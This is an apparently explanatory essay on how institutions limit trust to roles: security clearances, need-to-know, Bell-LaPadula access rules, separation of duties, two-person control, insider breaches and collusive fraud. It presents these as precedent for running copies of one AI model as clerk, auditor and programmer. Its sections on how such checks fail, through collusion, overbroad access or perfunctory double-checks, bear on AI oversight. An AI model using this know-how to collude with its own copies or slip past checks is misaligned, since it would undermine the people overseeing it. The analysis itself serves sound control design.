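# Compartmentalized trust in human institutions as a precedent for AI roles

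## What does it mean to trust someone in one role only?

Role-scoped trust means relying on someone or something for a stated task, with stated access, and not for other tasks. A hospital can rely on a pharmacist to dispense morphine without letting her perform surgery, and a firm can let a clerk enter invoices for years without letting him sign checks. Governments, banks and armed forces have formalized this ordinary habit because they have to entrust secrets, money and weapons to people who could do great damage with them. Security specialists call such a person an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who could use it to do harm, on purpose or by mistake. Organizations that give work to AI systems now have a new kind of insider, and the practices developed for people are the closest precedent they have.

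### A trusts B to do X

Trust nearly always has three terms, even when people mention only two, as in "Alice trusts Bob." The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote in 2002, "Trust is generally a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* includes his sentence alongside two variants. In one, A trusts B in some domain, such as medicine or money. In the other, from the philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), A trusts B with some valued thing, C. Hardin's wording suits a payment, which is an act, while Baier's suits a secret, because A mostly wants B to keep it and do nothing.

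Baier begins with the fact that nobody can look after everything they care about. A collector cannot guard her stamps at all hours, and people need even more help with their health, children and reputation. But whoever takes care of a thing is also very well placed to harm it, because helping and harming require the same access. Baier therefore defines trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to ill will that one thinks possible but does not expect. An institution cannot remove that vulnerability without also giving up the help, but it can decide how much of what it values to put within any one person's reach. It does this by specifying the third place of the trust relation, which is what the person is trusted with (C) or trusted to do (X).

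People can fail in that third place while meaning well. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and sets about painting it. However kind his intentions, he has acted in an untrustworthy way *as a babysitter*, because he took on the care of more than the parents gave him. She adds the case of a friend who hears one's troubles in confidence and then, without asking, goes off to fix them. The friend had been trusted with knowledge of the affair and not with its management. (Institutions draw the same line when they let someone read a file but not act on it.)

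Baier thinks that normal people pick up the cues that mark these limits, but she doubts that anyone can spell the limits out in full. A reader of her draft suggested that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. She answered that the mailboxes in Washington were sealed on Inauguration Day. So even a small role can call for judgment about what the role is.

Philosophers usually hold that trust requires more than reliance. Baier notes that Kant's neighbors could use his regular habits as a clock, but if he had slept in one morning they would have been disappointed, hardly betrayed. For her, trust also requires depending on the other person's good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, past some threshold, the more A monitors and constrains B, the less A trusts B. By that standard, much of what institutions do with locks, audits and second signatures is closer to reliance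 than to full trust. Role-scoped trust requires only reliance, so the term can apply to a machine whether or not a machine could betray anyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Karen Jones objects that the three-place picture, "X trusts Y to do Z", leaves out "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Paul Faulkner argues that the shorter forms, "X is trusting" and "X trusts Y", are the fundamental ones. A bank can restrict a cashier's access whoever is right, but the dispute raises a doubt about how far trust can be narrowed to a role. If trusting Bob to do a particular task grows out of trusting Bob, then a judgment about the role alone will always miss something. Governments seem to have had a similar concern, since they assess the whole person for a security clearance before deciding which documents that person will read.

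### Ability and willingness

For A's reliance on B to succeed, B must be both able and willing to do X, and a person can easily be one without the other. A driving test can establish that someone knows how to park, but not whether he will drive home drunk. A background check is meant to assess willingness, and it may turn up no debts or foreign payments without showing whether the applicant can read a radar image.

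Some theorists don't separate a person's ability from his motives. The sociologist Diego Gambetta wrote in 1988 that to call someone trustworthy is to think he is likely enough to do something helpful, or at least harmless, that cooperating with him is worth considering. *The practice of trust* traces two later accounts to this definition, which differ over what A should assess when deciding whether to trust B to do X. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, whose model is a standard one in management research, have A assess B's ability separately from his benevolence and integrity. Margaret Levi, following Hardin, has A ask whether doing X is in B's own interest. Gambetta's single probability may be all an employer needs to decide whether to hire a bookkeeper, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do about the remaining risk, because training would correct clumsiness but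 would only make a dishonest bookkeeper better at cheating.

Ability is usually easier to test within a role than willingness, since skills attach to tasks and a supervisor can watch B do X twenty times. If the person relying on B cannot judge the work, someone else can vouch for it. Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, observes that most people cannot fully judge the competence of their own doctors and lawyers. He describes third-party certification as one way to fill this gap, from a neighbor's recommendation of a plumber to the backing of a professional body. Observation reveals less about willingness, because an honest cashier and a patient thief may behave identically for years, so twenty good performances may be evidence only of skill.

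On Katherine Hawley's "commitment account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length, an institution that wants someone for one job doesn't need to know his motives. He is trustworthy in a specific respect if he does what he has a commitment to do, for whatever reason, and a role can give him that commitment. Margaret Urban Walker similarly allows for motives such as pride in one's role and fear of penalties. A cashier who doesn't steal from the till only because he is afraid of prison would then count as a trustworthy cashier. That seems right within limits, and it is roughly the view a bank takes. But his fear lasts only as long as he expects to be caught, so the bank has to keep giving him reason to expect it. The bank has also learned very little about how he would behave in a job where nobody counts the money.

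Nancy Nyquist Potter distinguishes specific trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships, from full trustworthiness, a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone. Jones doubts that full trustworthiness can be a virtue, because two people may count on the same person for incompatible things, and he then has to let one of them down. An auditor who also keeps the books faces this conflict. The manager relies on him to close the accounts on time, and the owners rely on him to find anything wrong with them. Even an auditor of better character would face the same conflict until somebody else took over one of the jobs.

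### Four ways to limit trust

Institutions limit trust in four main ways. They restrict who gets in, what those people learn, what they can do, and what they can do alone.

A security clearance means that officials have investigated a person's background and judged him or her eligible for access to classified information at all. In the United States, *Executive Order 12968* (1995), published in the Federal Register, sets the basic rules for this.

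Need-to-know limits what people learn after they are cleared. Under the same order, eligible employees may see only the specific information they need for an authorized government task. Whoever already holds the information decides whether they need it, and has a duty to challenge requests that look unfounded. At least on paper, a junior analyst can therefore refuse a request from a general with the highest clearance.

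Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The University of Missouri System, for example, has a policy that no individual should be able to initiate, approve and review the same action. Ideally, a different employee handles each of five jobs: authorizing a transaction, recording it, verifying it, holding the money or goods, and reviewing the whole as a manager. If the employee who takes in the cash cannot alter the ledger, a theft leaves a mismatch between the two that a colleague can find.

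Two-person control limits what people can do alone. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) states the aim of ensuring that no lone individual can perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon. Both people are present and watch each other, whereas separation of duties passes work from desk to desk, often over days. In American missile silos, the layout helps enforce the rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

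The practices overlap in use, as the Air Force team shows. Its members must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duties, so the US Air Force has some evidence about their willingness before they go near a weapon. They also need training, knowledge of the safety requirements for the task, and the ability to detect an incorrect act promptly. These requirements concern an unusual sort of competence, since each member can check the other only by understanding the other's work well enough to tell a correct procedure from a dangerous one.

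A US Department of Defense directive on nuclear weapons shows how specific this trust can be. Only a small group of carefully vetted people may have "Sigma 14" information, which covers how someone might defeat the safeguards against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The directive bars these people from any two-person team that could give them access to a weapon. They have done nothing wrong, and by most measures they are among the people the government trusts most, but the knowledge that makes them useful in one role would make them more dangerous in the other.

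### One model, three jobs

An AI model is a trained system defined by its weights, a list of numbers that commonly runs to billions. Developers adjust these numbers during training until the system's output is good enough. The weights encode the model's knowledge and behavioral tendencies, but none of them is labeled "bookkeeping" or "honesty", and an engineer cannot simply look up either one. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model many times over.

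Each running instance of a model is a copy with the same weights, which in ordinary use do not change as it works. Copies differ mainly in their context, which is the instructions, documents and history each one has at the time. Two copies with identical contexts can still give different answers, because operators usually have the model pick at random among likely next words. An agent is a copy that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for people to read.

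Suppose a wholesaler of kitchen equipment uses one such model. The finance manager starts a copy with a clerk's instructions, the day's invoices and a tool for queuing payments. The head of audit starts a second copy with a list of checks to run and permission to read the ledger but not to change it. An engineer starts a third to work on a bug in the payment software. Within an hour, the same model is working as the firm's accounts clerk, auditor and programmer.

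The firm has separated its duties by access. The clerk copy cannot alter the ledger's history, the audit copy cannot pay anyone, and neither has the other's documents in its context. The separation is less clear when one considers who is doing the work, because the same set of weights is behind the payment, the check on the payment and the program that records both. A flaw in those weights may turn up in all three places. The Missouri policy would clearly have barred a single human employee from doing all three jobs.

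Most accounts clerks could not rewrite the payment software even if they wanted to, which helps keep them in their role. The clerk copy has all the programmer copy's skill, so only its instructions, tools and permissions make it a clerk, a situation that human institutions seldom have to consider.

Institutions developed clearance, need-to-know, separation of duties and two-person control for separate people, each with their own memory, loyalties and career to lose. Which of these practices depend on people being separate in this way, and which would still work for copies of one model?

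## How do clearances and need-to-know rules limit what trusted people can learn?

Clearance and need-to-know are the two practices that limit what people can know, and the United States has documented its rules for both in unusual detail. Officials mark secrets Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by how much harm a leak would do. Millions of people hold a clearance for one of these levels.

### Three conditions for access

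Executive Order 12968, in the Federal Register, limits access to classified information to people who have been found eligible, have a demonstrated need-to-know and have signed a nondisclosure agreement.

Except in agencies where every employee must be eligible, an employer may request a clearance for someone only if it can foresee a need for one, and not merely to let that person move around a building more easily. The applicant answers a long questionnaire about his or her past. People who get access must also agree in writing to let investigators obtain their bank, credit and foreign travel records in certain circumstances until three years after the access ends. Investigators check the applicant's background, and trained officials called adjudicators then weigh the findings. Adjudicators disregard rank and title, and they must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which in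 practice means against the applicant.

A recent Pentagon legal opinion further separated the job of investigating people for clearances from the job of judging them. According to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026), the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) may not run clearance hearings because it also conducts the investigations.

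A favorable decision does not by itself open a single file, since need-to-know still applies to each one. When the need ends, access ends too, but eligibility can outlast it. If the same employee needs access again within five years of the last investigation, officials can reapprove it without a new one, provided that nothing relevant has changed. Eligibility without access is common enough that the Pentagon counts it separately, as the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) record. (The council is the interagency body in charge of reforming federal vetting.)

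### The whole person

Adjudicators work from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which contains ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The 13 guidelines cover:

- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behavior, personal conduct and finances;
- alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions;
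- criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

Most of the guidelines for granting a clearance concern a person's life in general, and only a few are mainly about work. Each one gives the reason its subject matters, then lists conditions that could count against an applicant and others that could offset them. An unpaid debt, for example, counts against someone, but less so if it followed a medical emergency and the person has kept to a repayment plan. Adjudicators also consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was, and whether it is likely to happen again.

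They then make an overall judgment from all the reliable information they have, favorable and unfavorable. ODNI calls this the "whole-person concept". They don't add up points, and a single serious enough problem can still lead to a denial.

The 2017 text was still the standard in 2026. A decision that year by the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over contractors' clearances, cites the directive by name. *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* (Walsh, Beaghley et al., 2026), a guide from the RAND research organization, also treats it as current. In September 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances* (Angell, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill in Congress that would stop agencies from refusing clearances over past marijuana use.

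In July 2026, an administrative judge denied a clearance to a 59-year-old contractor for conduct that had little to do with classified documents (Cefola, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01046*). The contractor, who had once worked in industrial security for the government, had saved employees' medical information and social security numbers on a shared drive in 2012. A later inquiry substantiated 11 allegations of misconduct, including a lack of candor. When an investigator asked him about the results in 2025, he repeatedly said he did not know them, although he had obtained a copy of the report eight months earlier. Cefola described the government's relationship with a cleared person as one that "transcends normal duty hours." The judge denied the clearance while acknowledging that people at work respected the man, who was not accused of leaking classified information.

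A clearance is a judgment about a whole person. The executive order ties its level to the job, but a submarine mechanic and a Korean linguist can hold the same Secret clearance. The need-to-know rule keeps the linguist out of the submarine manuals. An institution that cleared people carefully but then let them read whatever their level allowed would barely limit trust by role.

### Does private conduct predict betrayal?

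The guidelines are based on the idea that people bring their character and troubles from home to work. Debts can suggest poor self-control, and they also push a person to find money, perhaps illegally. Unexplained wealth may come from an ongoing crime, including espionage. Foreign ties can divide someone's loyalty or give a foreign government a way to pressure them. Lying to investigators is especially damaging because the process relies on applicants for much of the information about them.

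Much of this evidence is indirect because, as ODNI concedes, "There is no positive test for allegiance," and adjudicators can look only for signs of its absence. ODNI still maintains that no amount of oversight can replace a person's integrity, so it does not regard need-to-know as a substitute for vetting.

The best-known research on whether these signs matter comes from PERSEREC, a research center the Defense Department set up in 1986 after discovering that John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes, had been betraying secrets for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) used PERSEREC's database to study 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses since 1947. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 percent, compared with 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second, at 22 percent.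 Sixty percent had volunteered, and 68 percent received no payment.

These figures give some support to asking about money and foreign ties, but less to the old picture of the spy as a debtor or blackmail victim trapped by a foreign service. An earlier Defense Department study, summarized by FAS (2008), found that outside coercion was becoming less important. It also found that offenders since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens with foreign ties, although 65 percent were born in the United States.

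But a study of spies cannot show how well the same signs would identify spies among everyone with a clearance. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 3.6 million cleared people are spies, and that some warning sign is present in 90 of the spies and in 5 percent of everyone else. Security staff would flag about 180,000 innocent people along with the 90 spies, so only about one flagged person in 2,000 would be a spy, even though the sign is strongly associated with espionage.

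Defenders of vetting fairly reply that adjudicators also screen for carelessness and bad judgment, which are much more common than spying, and are not trying to identify spies one by one. The government has chosen to tolerate many wrongful refusals to avoid a few disasters. It is hard to measure how many disasters this has prevented, because people who are refused clearance never get the chance to leak anything. Herbig also found that a growing share of offenders held no clearance, so better adjudication would not have stopped them.

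### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Even an accurate judgment of someone's trustworthiness goes out of date. Officials used to reinvestigate people with a Top Secret clearance every five years and people with a Secret clearance every ten (Vergun, 2021, *All DOD personnel now receive continuous security vetting*). If someone began gambling a month after a clean reinvestigation, officials might not have looked again for years.

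Continuous vetting replaces that cycle with automated record checks that alert security staff, and with further investigation when an event calls for it. *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, from OPM, the federal government's personnel office, describes the aim as catching risks in near real time instead of once every five years. By October 2021, the Defense Department had enrolled all of its cleared service members, civilians and contractors, about 3.6 million people. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Contractors must still submit a new questionnaire every five years under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

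So far the results are mixed. The checks turn up problems that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. But people have to investigate the serious alerts, and the backlog of these cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing risk "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. Contractors have also complained, and *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that they want data on how DCSA handles alerts.

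The method also works best on problems that leave a record. An arrest or a bankruptcy will probably show up in a database, but a change of political conviction or a grudge against a supervisor will not.

### The access rule

Need-to-know is harder to automate than a criminal-records check because it depends on what someone is working on. Institutions usually approximate it with compartments, which are named bodies of information that each require separate permission beyond a general clearance. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organization MITRE turned clearance levels and compartments into a mathematical rule that a computer could apply.

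In the Bell-LaPadula model, every person and every document has a label with two parts, a level and a set of compartments. Write L(p) and C(p) for a person's level and compartments, and L(d) and C(d) for a document's. The person may read the document only if

L(p) ≥ L(d) and C(d) ⊆ C(p).

In words, the person's level must be at least as high as the document's, and the person's compartments must include all of the document's.

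Suppose Ruth has a Top Secret clearance and belongs to the compartment SATELLITE. Daniel has only a Secret clearance, but he belongs to both SATELLITE and SUBMARINE.

| Document | Label | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of satellite passes | Secret, {SATELLITE} | may read | may read |
| Report on a flaw in the satellite's camera | Top Secret, {SATELLITE} | may read | may not: level too low |
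| Study of tracking submarines from orbit | Secret, {SATELLITE, SUBMARINE} | may not: lacks SUBMARINE | may read |

Suppose Ruth has a higher clearance than Daniel, but only Daniel has been admitted to a compartment on submarines. He can read submarine material that she cannot, so neither has strictly more access than the other. Clearance levels rank people by how much they are trusted overall, while compartments let an institution trust Ruth more than Daniel in general and still trust Daniel more about submarines.

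The model also restricts writing. While Ruth has the camera report open, she may not write to a Secret file, because she could accidentally copy Top Secret text where Daniel could read it, or a malicious program running under her name could do so. Finally, the model includes a table of who may use which files, so an administrator can refuse Ruth a particular satellite document even though her label would allow it. This table comes closer to real need-to-know than compartments do, but someone has to keep it up to date.

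A computer can enforce these rules perfectly and still let the wrong person read a file if the labels are too broad. It also cannot make people forget what they have learned. When Daniel leaves the submarine project, an administrator can remove SUBMARINE from his label in a few seconds, but Daniel will still remember the study. The government then depends on his nondisclosure agreement, his fear of prosecution and his character, which may be the best argument for vetting him as a whole person at the start.

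### Four breaches

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union three years later and continued, with breaks, until his arrest in 2001. He had looked like a good risk, a churchgoing father of six with strong anti-communist views. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded in 2003 that he had escaped detection because of the FBI's poor internal security, not because he was especially clever. He never took a polygraph test in his 25 years there, and he put much of the Soviet cash into a savings account in his own name. Vetting failed mainly after he was hired. The FBI also failed to enforce need-to-know, so Hanssen could search its computerized case files for his own name to find out whether anyone suspected him.

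Chelsea Manning's case was mostly a failure of need-to-know. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents in 2010, including about 250,000 State Department cables. Her job was to analyze militias around Baghdad, but the military's network for Secret material also let her read a cable from the American embassy in Iceland. She could read it without bypassing any barrier because whoever decided to share the cables so widely had in effect treated a Secret clearance as a need to know them. Vetting failed to a lesser degree, because supervisors had seen her in serious distress but did not suspend her access in time.

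Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of its documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that requires control over the computers but rarely requires reading what is on them. The NSA's systems did not separate the two well, so the fault lay in how the need-to-know rule was enforced, not in the rule itself. The agency soon announced a two-person rule for administrators. Officials also criticized his 2011 reinvestigation, which had not properly followed up a problem at his previous employer, the CIA. A better reinvestigation might have kept him out. But Snowden's stated motive was his objection to the NSA's surveillance, and questions about debts and drinking are poorly suited to detecting such an objection. Herbig's study classifies both Manning and Snowden under leaks rather than classic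 espionage.

Jack Teixeira, a young airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents to an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. He needed a Top Secret clearance to work on those networks, but his job did not require him to study the war in Ukraine. According to the Air Force Inspector General's report that December, people in his unit saw him taking notes on intelligence, told him to stop, and later told him to stop his "deep dives" into the material. But they did not cut off his access or report everything they knew to security officials. Here people failed to enforce the rules, whereas the failure in Snowden's case was largely technological. Teixeira's case also raises doubts about vetting, since he had received his clearance despite a high school suspension over remarks about weapons.

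All four had passed vetting and held valid clearances. These cases are a biased sample, because nobody hears about the applicants whom adjudicators rightly refused. Still, the damage each person did depended on how much they could access once cleared, which in every case was far more than their work required.

### The cost of withholding

Giving everyone less information has dangers of its own. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, criticized need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. Often they can't. An intelligence report that means nothing to the person who holds it may matter a great deal to someone in another agency, who can't ask for it because he doesn't know it exists.

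In January 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the 9/11 hijackers, had a visa to enter the United States, but it did not get him onto a watchlist until August 2001. Late that month, an FBI agent in New York working on an earlier al-Qaeda bombing asked to join the search for him. An analyst at headquarters told the agent to stay out of it because she believed the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations excluded him. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. Nobody can know whether the agent would have found Mihdhar in time.

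Her mistake is easy to make in a system that punishes people for sharing too much but rarely for sharing too little. Security officers left to themselves will tend to err on the side of secrecy, because a leak produces a culprit and a list of lost documents, while the harm from withholding usually goes unnoticed. The Commission wanted agencies to reward sharing and to move from "need to know" toward "need to share".

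The government shared more information after 2001, which is part of the reason Manning had such broad access to diplomatic cables. After the 2010 leak, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military's Secret network, which also shut out analysts who had a good use for the cables.

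## How do separation of duties and two-person control limit what trusted people can do?

An institution cannot protect itself from trusted people by withholding information they need to do their jobs. An accounts clerk has to know her suppliers' bank details, and a missile officer has to know how to launch a missile. For jobs like these, institutions rely on separation of duties and two-person control, which let people know what their work requires but give nobody enough power to do the most harmful things alone.

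### One payment, four people

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler has people in its accounts office instead of copies of a model, and a manufacturer bills it $8,000 for saucepans. Asha keeps the list of suppliers and enters the manufacturer's name and bank details. Ben compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, then approves it. Carla releases the money. At the end of the month, Dmitri reconciles the account by comparing the bank's list of payments with the firm's ledger and looking into any difference.

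This is a slow way to buy saucepans. The reason for it becomes clear if one person takes over two of the jobs.

| Jobs in one person's hands | Fraud this would allow | Who could stop it if the jobs were separate |
|---|---|---|
| Entering suppliers and approving invoices | Invent a supplier, give it one's own bank account and approve its invoices | Ben, who would find no order or delivery behind the invoice |
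| Entering suppliers and releasing money | Swap a real supplier's bank details for one's own just before a payment | Carla, if she compares the account number with the one on the invoice |
| Approving invoices and releasing money | Pay a friend's company for goods that never came | Carla, if she asks to see the delivery note |
| Releasing money and reconciling the account | Send out a payment that nobody approved and explain away the gap in the ledger | Dmitri, who would find a payment with no invoice behind it |

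The same splits catch honest mistakes, such as a payment of $80,000 for an $8,000 invoice. They do much less against a real manufacturer that inflates its prices and shares the difference with Ben, because the order, delivery note and invoice all match.

### How many people would a theft need?

Computer scientists have a precise way to say how well an organization has divided a task. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, start from the set of permissions that the task requires. The task has protection of degree k if no group of fewer than k people holds all of those permissions between them. Write P for the permissions that the task requires and A(u) for the permissions that person u holds. Then, for every group G of fewer than k people,

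P ⊄ ⋃ A(u), with the union taken over everyone in G.

Paying a new supplier takes three permissions: to enter the supplier, to approve the invoice and to release the money. Asha, Ben and Carla hold one each, so k is 3. If Asha goes on vacation and a manager gives her permission to Ben, then Ben and Carla can make the payment between them, and k falls to 2. If the owner has an administrator account that can do everything, k is 1, however carefully the firm has divided the other jobs. (Dmitri's permission is not in P, because the money has gone by the time he sees the bank statement. He makes a theft harder to hide, which may deter it, but he can't block it.)

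Working out k is easy for four people but hard for a large company. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a company's permissions meet such a requirement is coNP-complete, which roughly means that every known method can become impractically slow as people and permissions multiply. Companies therefore tend to enforce simpler rules that a computer can check quickly, such as "nobody may be both a buyer and a payer." But verifying that a list of these rules ensures at least k people are needed is, in general, just as hard. A firm can obey every rule on its list and still have a gap, although good algorithms often find such gaps in practice.

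A more basic limit of the definition is that k counts everyone who must take part in a payment, including people who may not know that anything is wrong. If Ben approves whatever Asha submits and Carla pays whatever Ben approves, Asha can steal by herself even though k is 3. Separation of duties ensures that several people handle a task, but each of them still has to check it.

### From two keys to AC-5

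The British computer scientist Roger Needham observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, since "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder adopted the idea in 1975 as one of their design principles for secure computers, calling it "separation of privilege." They also recommended least privilege, giving a person or program only the permissions its task requires. Least privilege keeps Asha's permissions few, but those few could still be enough for a theft, and separation of privilege addresses that risk.

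In 1987, computer security mostly followed the armed forces in focusing on leaks, which the Bell-LaPadula rules are designed to prevent. That year, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney pointed out that businesses tend to worry more about fraud and error. A bank usually suffers more when someone alters a balance than when someone reads it. Computer security specialists held a workshop that October in response to Clark and Wilson's paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

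Clark and Wilson proposed two safeguards. The first, the well-formed transaction, is a program that employees must use to change the books. It keeps the books internally consistent, for example by matching every debit with a credit. But consistent books can still be false. Clark and Wilson noted that computers "do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world," so a computer cannot tell whether an order of saucepans arrived. The second safeguard, separation of duties, deals with this problem by having one employee order the pans and another count them at the loading dock.

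An institution can make these splits permanent or decide them case by case. Under a fixed split, Ben approves invoices and can never release money. This is easy to check, but a small office may not have enough people for it, especially when some are on leave. Under a case-by-case split, Ben may approve some invoices and pay others, as long as he never pays one that he approved. The computer system then has to record who did what to each invoice. Nash and Poland described a policy of this kind from commercial practice that the US government's standard mechanisms for secure computers could not enforce by themselves.

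A fixed split can fail when people change jobs. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob orders goods, then loses his permission to order and gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, even though he never held both permissions at once. To prevent this, the firm has to close Bob's open orders before he moves, or keep a history of them, which brings back some of the record-keeping that the fixed split avoided.

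NIST, the US standards agency, now lists separation of duties as control AC-5 in its catalog of safeguards for federal computer systems. Each organization must decide which duties need separating, write them down, and set people's access to match. NIST's guidance suggests that whoever administers access should not also administer the audit logs. Otherwise an administrator could give himself access to a file, read it, and delete the evidence.

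### Two people at once

Separation of duties works well for payments, which can wait and which a bank can sometimes reverse. It is poorly suited to acts such as a missile launch, which could do irreversible harm in seconds, so institutions use two-person control for those instead.

The procedure for launching American Minuteman missiles applies this rule several times. When an order arrives, both officers on duty compare its code with one in a sealed envelope. They keep the envelope in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. If the codes match, each officer inserts a launch key, and they turn the keys together. A crew in another launch center must also verify the order and turn its own keys before the missiles launch, so four people have to agree that the order is genuine.

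Launch crews do not have to agree that a nuclear launch is wise. The president can order one without anyone else's consent, and the crews' checks establish only that the order came through the proper channels. In the 1970s the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who had asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Two-person control protects only the steps where an institution uses it, and here no one uses it for the president's decision to launch.

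A second person is of limited use without the ability to recognize a wrong act, which the Air Force requires. After a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane in March 2015, many airlines adopted a weaker rule that sent a flight attendant into the cockpit whenever one pilot left. An attendant can open the door for the captain, which might have saved that flight, but most attendants could not tell a dangerous autopilot setting from a normal one. German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017.

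Both members of an Air Force team must first pass the Personnel Reliability Program. The program dates from the Cold War, and the Defense Department later extended it to people who handle chemical and biological weapons. It covers a person's medical and psychological condition and their conduct at work and at home, and the evaluation continues for as long as they hold the job. Under department policy, failing is not a punishment and does not necessarily make someone less suitable for other duties, so certification is a fairly pure case of trust limited to a particular role.

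Even closely screened people are not left alone with the weapon, because screening sometimes misses someone dangerous, and the partner guards against those misses. Two-person control cannot protect against a pair who are both dangerous, but screening makes such a pair less likely. This reasoning holds only if the two people's failures are largely unrelated.

### Fraud by one person and by several

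Employees who are meant to check one another can defeat both practices by colluding. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has surveyed its members about insider fraud for 30 years. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners described 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

People acting alone committed 51 percent of the frauds, with a median loss of $55,000. Pairs committed 18 percent, with a median of $125,000. Groups of three or more committed the remaining 31 percent, with a median of $324,000, almost six times the median for people acting alone. The ranges overlap a lot, since a quarter of the lone thieves took $250,000 or more.

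ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, and it fits the idea that separation of duties limits a lone thief to small sums. But the figures can't establish it, because large frauds may need more people, and people in a position to steal millions may also be senior enough to recruit subordinates. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for ordinary employees.

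Nor does the large share of group frauds show that separation fails. A firm that separated its duties perfectly would suffer *only* from collusion, because no other kind of fraud would succeed there. A better sign of its value is that more than half of the cases involved either missing controls or someone overriding the controls that existed. (Twelve percent of the fraudsters had shown an unwillingness to share their duties, which looks like conscientiousness until someone else opens the files.)

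Many of the accomplices did not work for the victim. Vendors made up 29 percent of them and customers 11 percent, while other employees made up 48 percent. The median loss was $240,000 in cases involving a vendor and $200,000 in those involving a fellow employee. Dividing work inside the saucepan wholesaler would not put a check on an outside party such as the saucepan manufacturer.

People can also be forced to collude. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault would open only if two managers worked together. Thieves took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them carry out £26 million. Better background checks would not have helped, since neither man needed to be dishonest. The rule still made the robbery harder to organize, because the thieves had to seize two families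 instead of one.

Despite such cases, security planners tend to discount conspiracies. Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts in which most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several insiders acting together. In one database, insider conspiracies accounted for about 10 percent of the major crimes recorded.

### Double-checking in a children's hospital

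Hospitals sometimes let researchers watch staff at work and count their mistakes, which banks and armies rarely allow. Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before a child gets it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, followed 298 nurses on nine wards of one such hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observed doses with the patients' records to find errors.

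The observers distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse gives the other information that could influence her answer, such as by announcing the dose before she has calculated it. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 3,296 of these (92.5 percent), an independent check for 36 (1 percent), and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5 percent. Counting signatures would have shown excellent compliance, even though few of the checks were independent.

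The primed checks had no measurable benefit. Where the rules required a double-check, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. (A ratio of 1 would mean errors were equally likely with and without the check.) Because so few doses went unchecked, the interval is wide enough to include anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to an increase of about a fifth. The study therefore does not prove that primed checks are useless, and 36 cases are far too few to judge independent checks.

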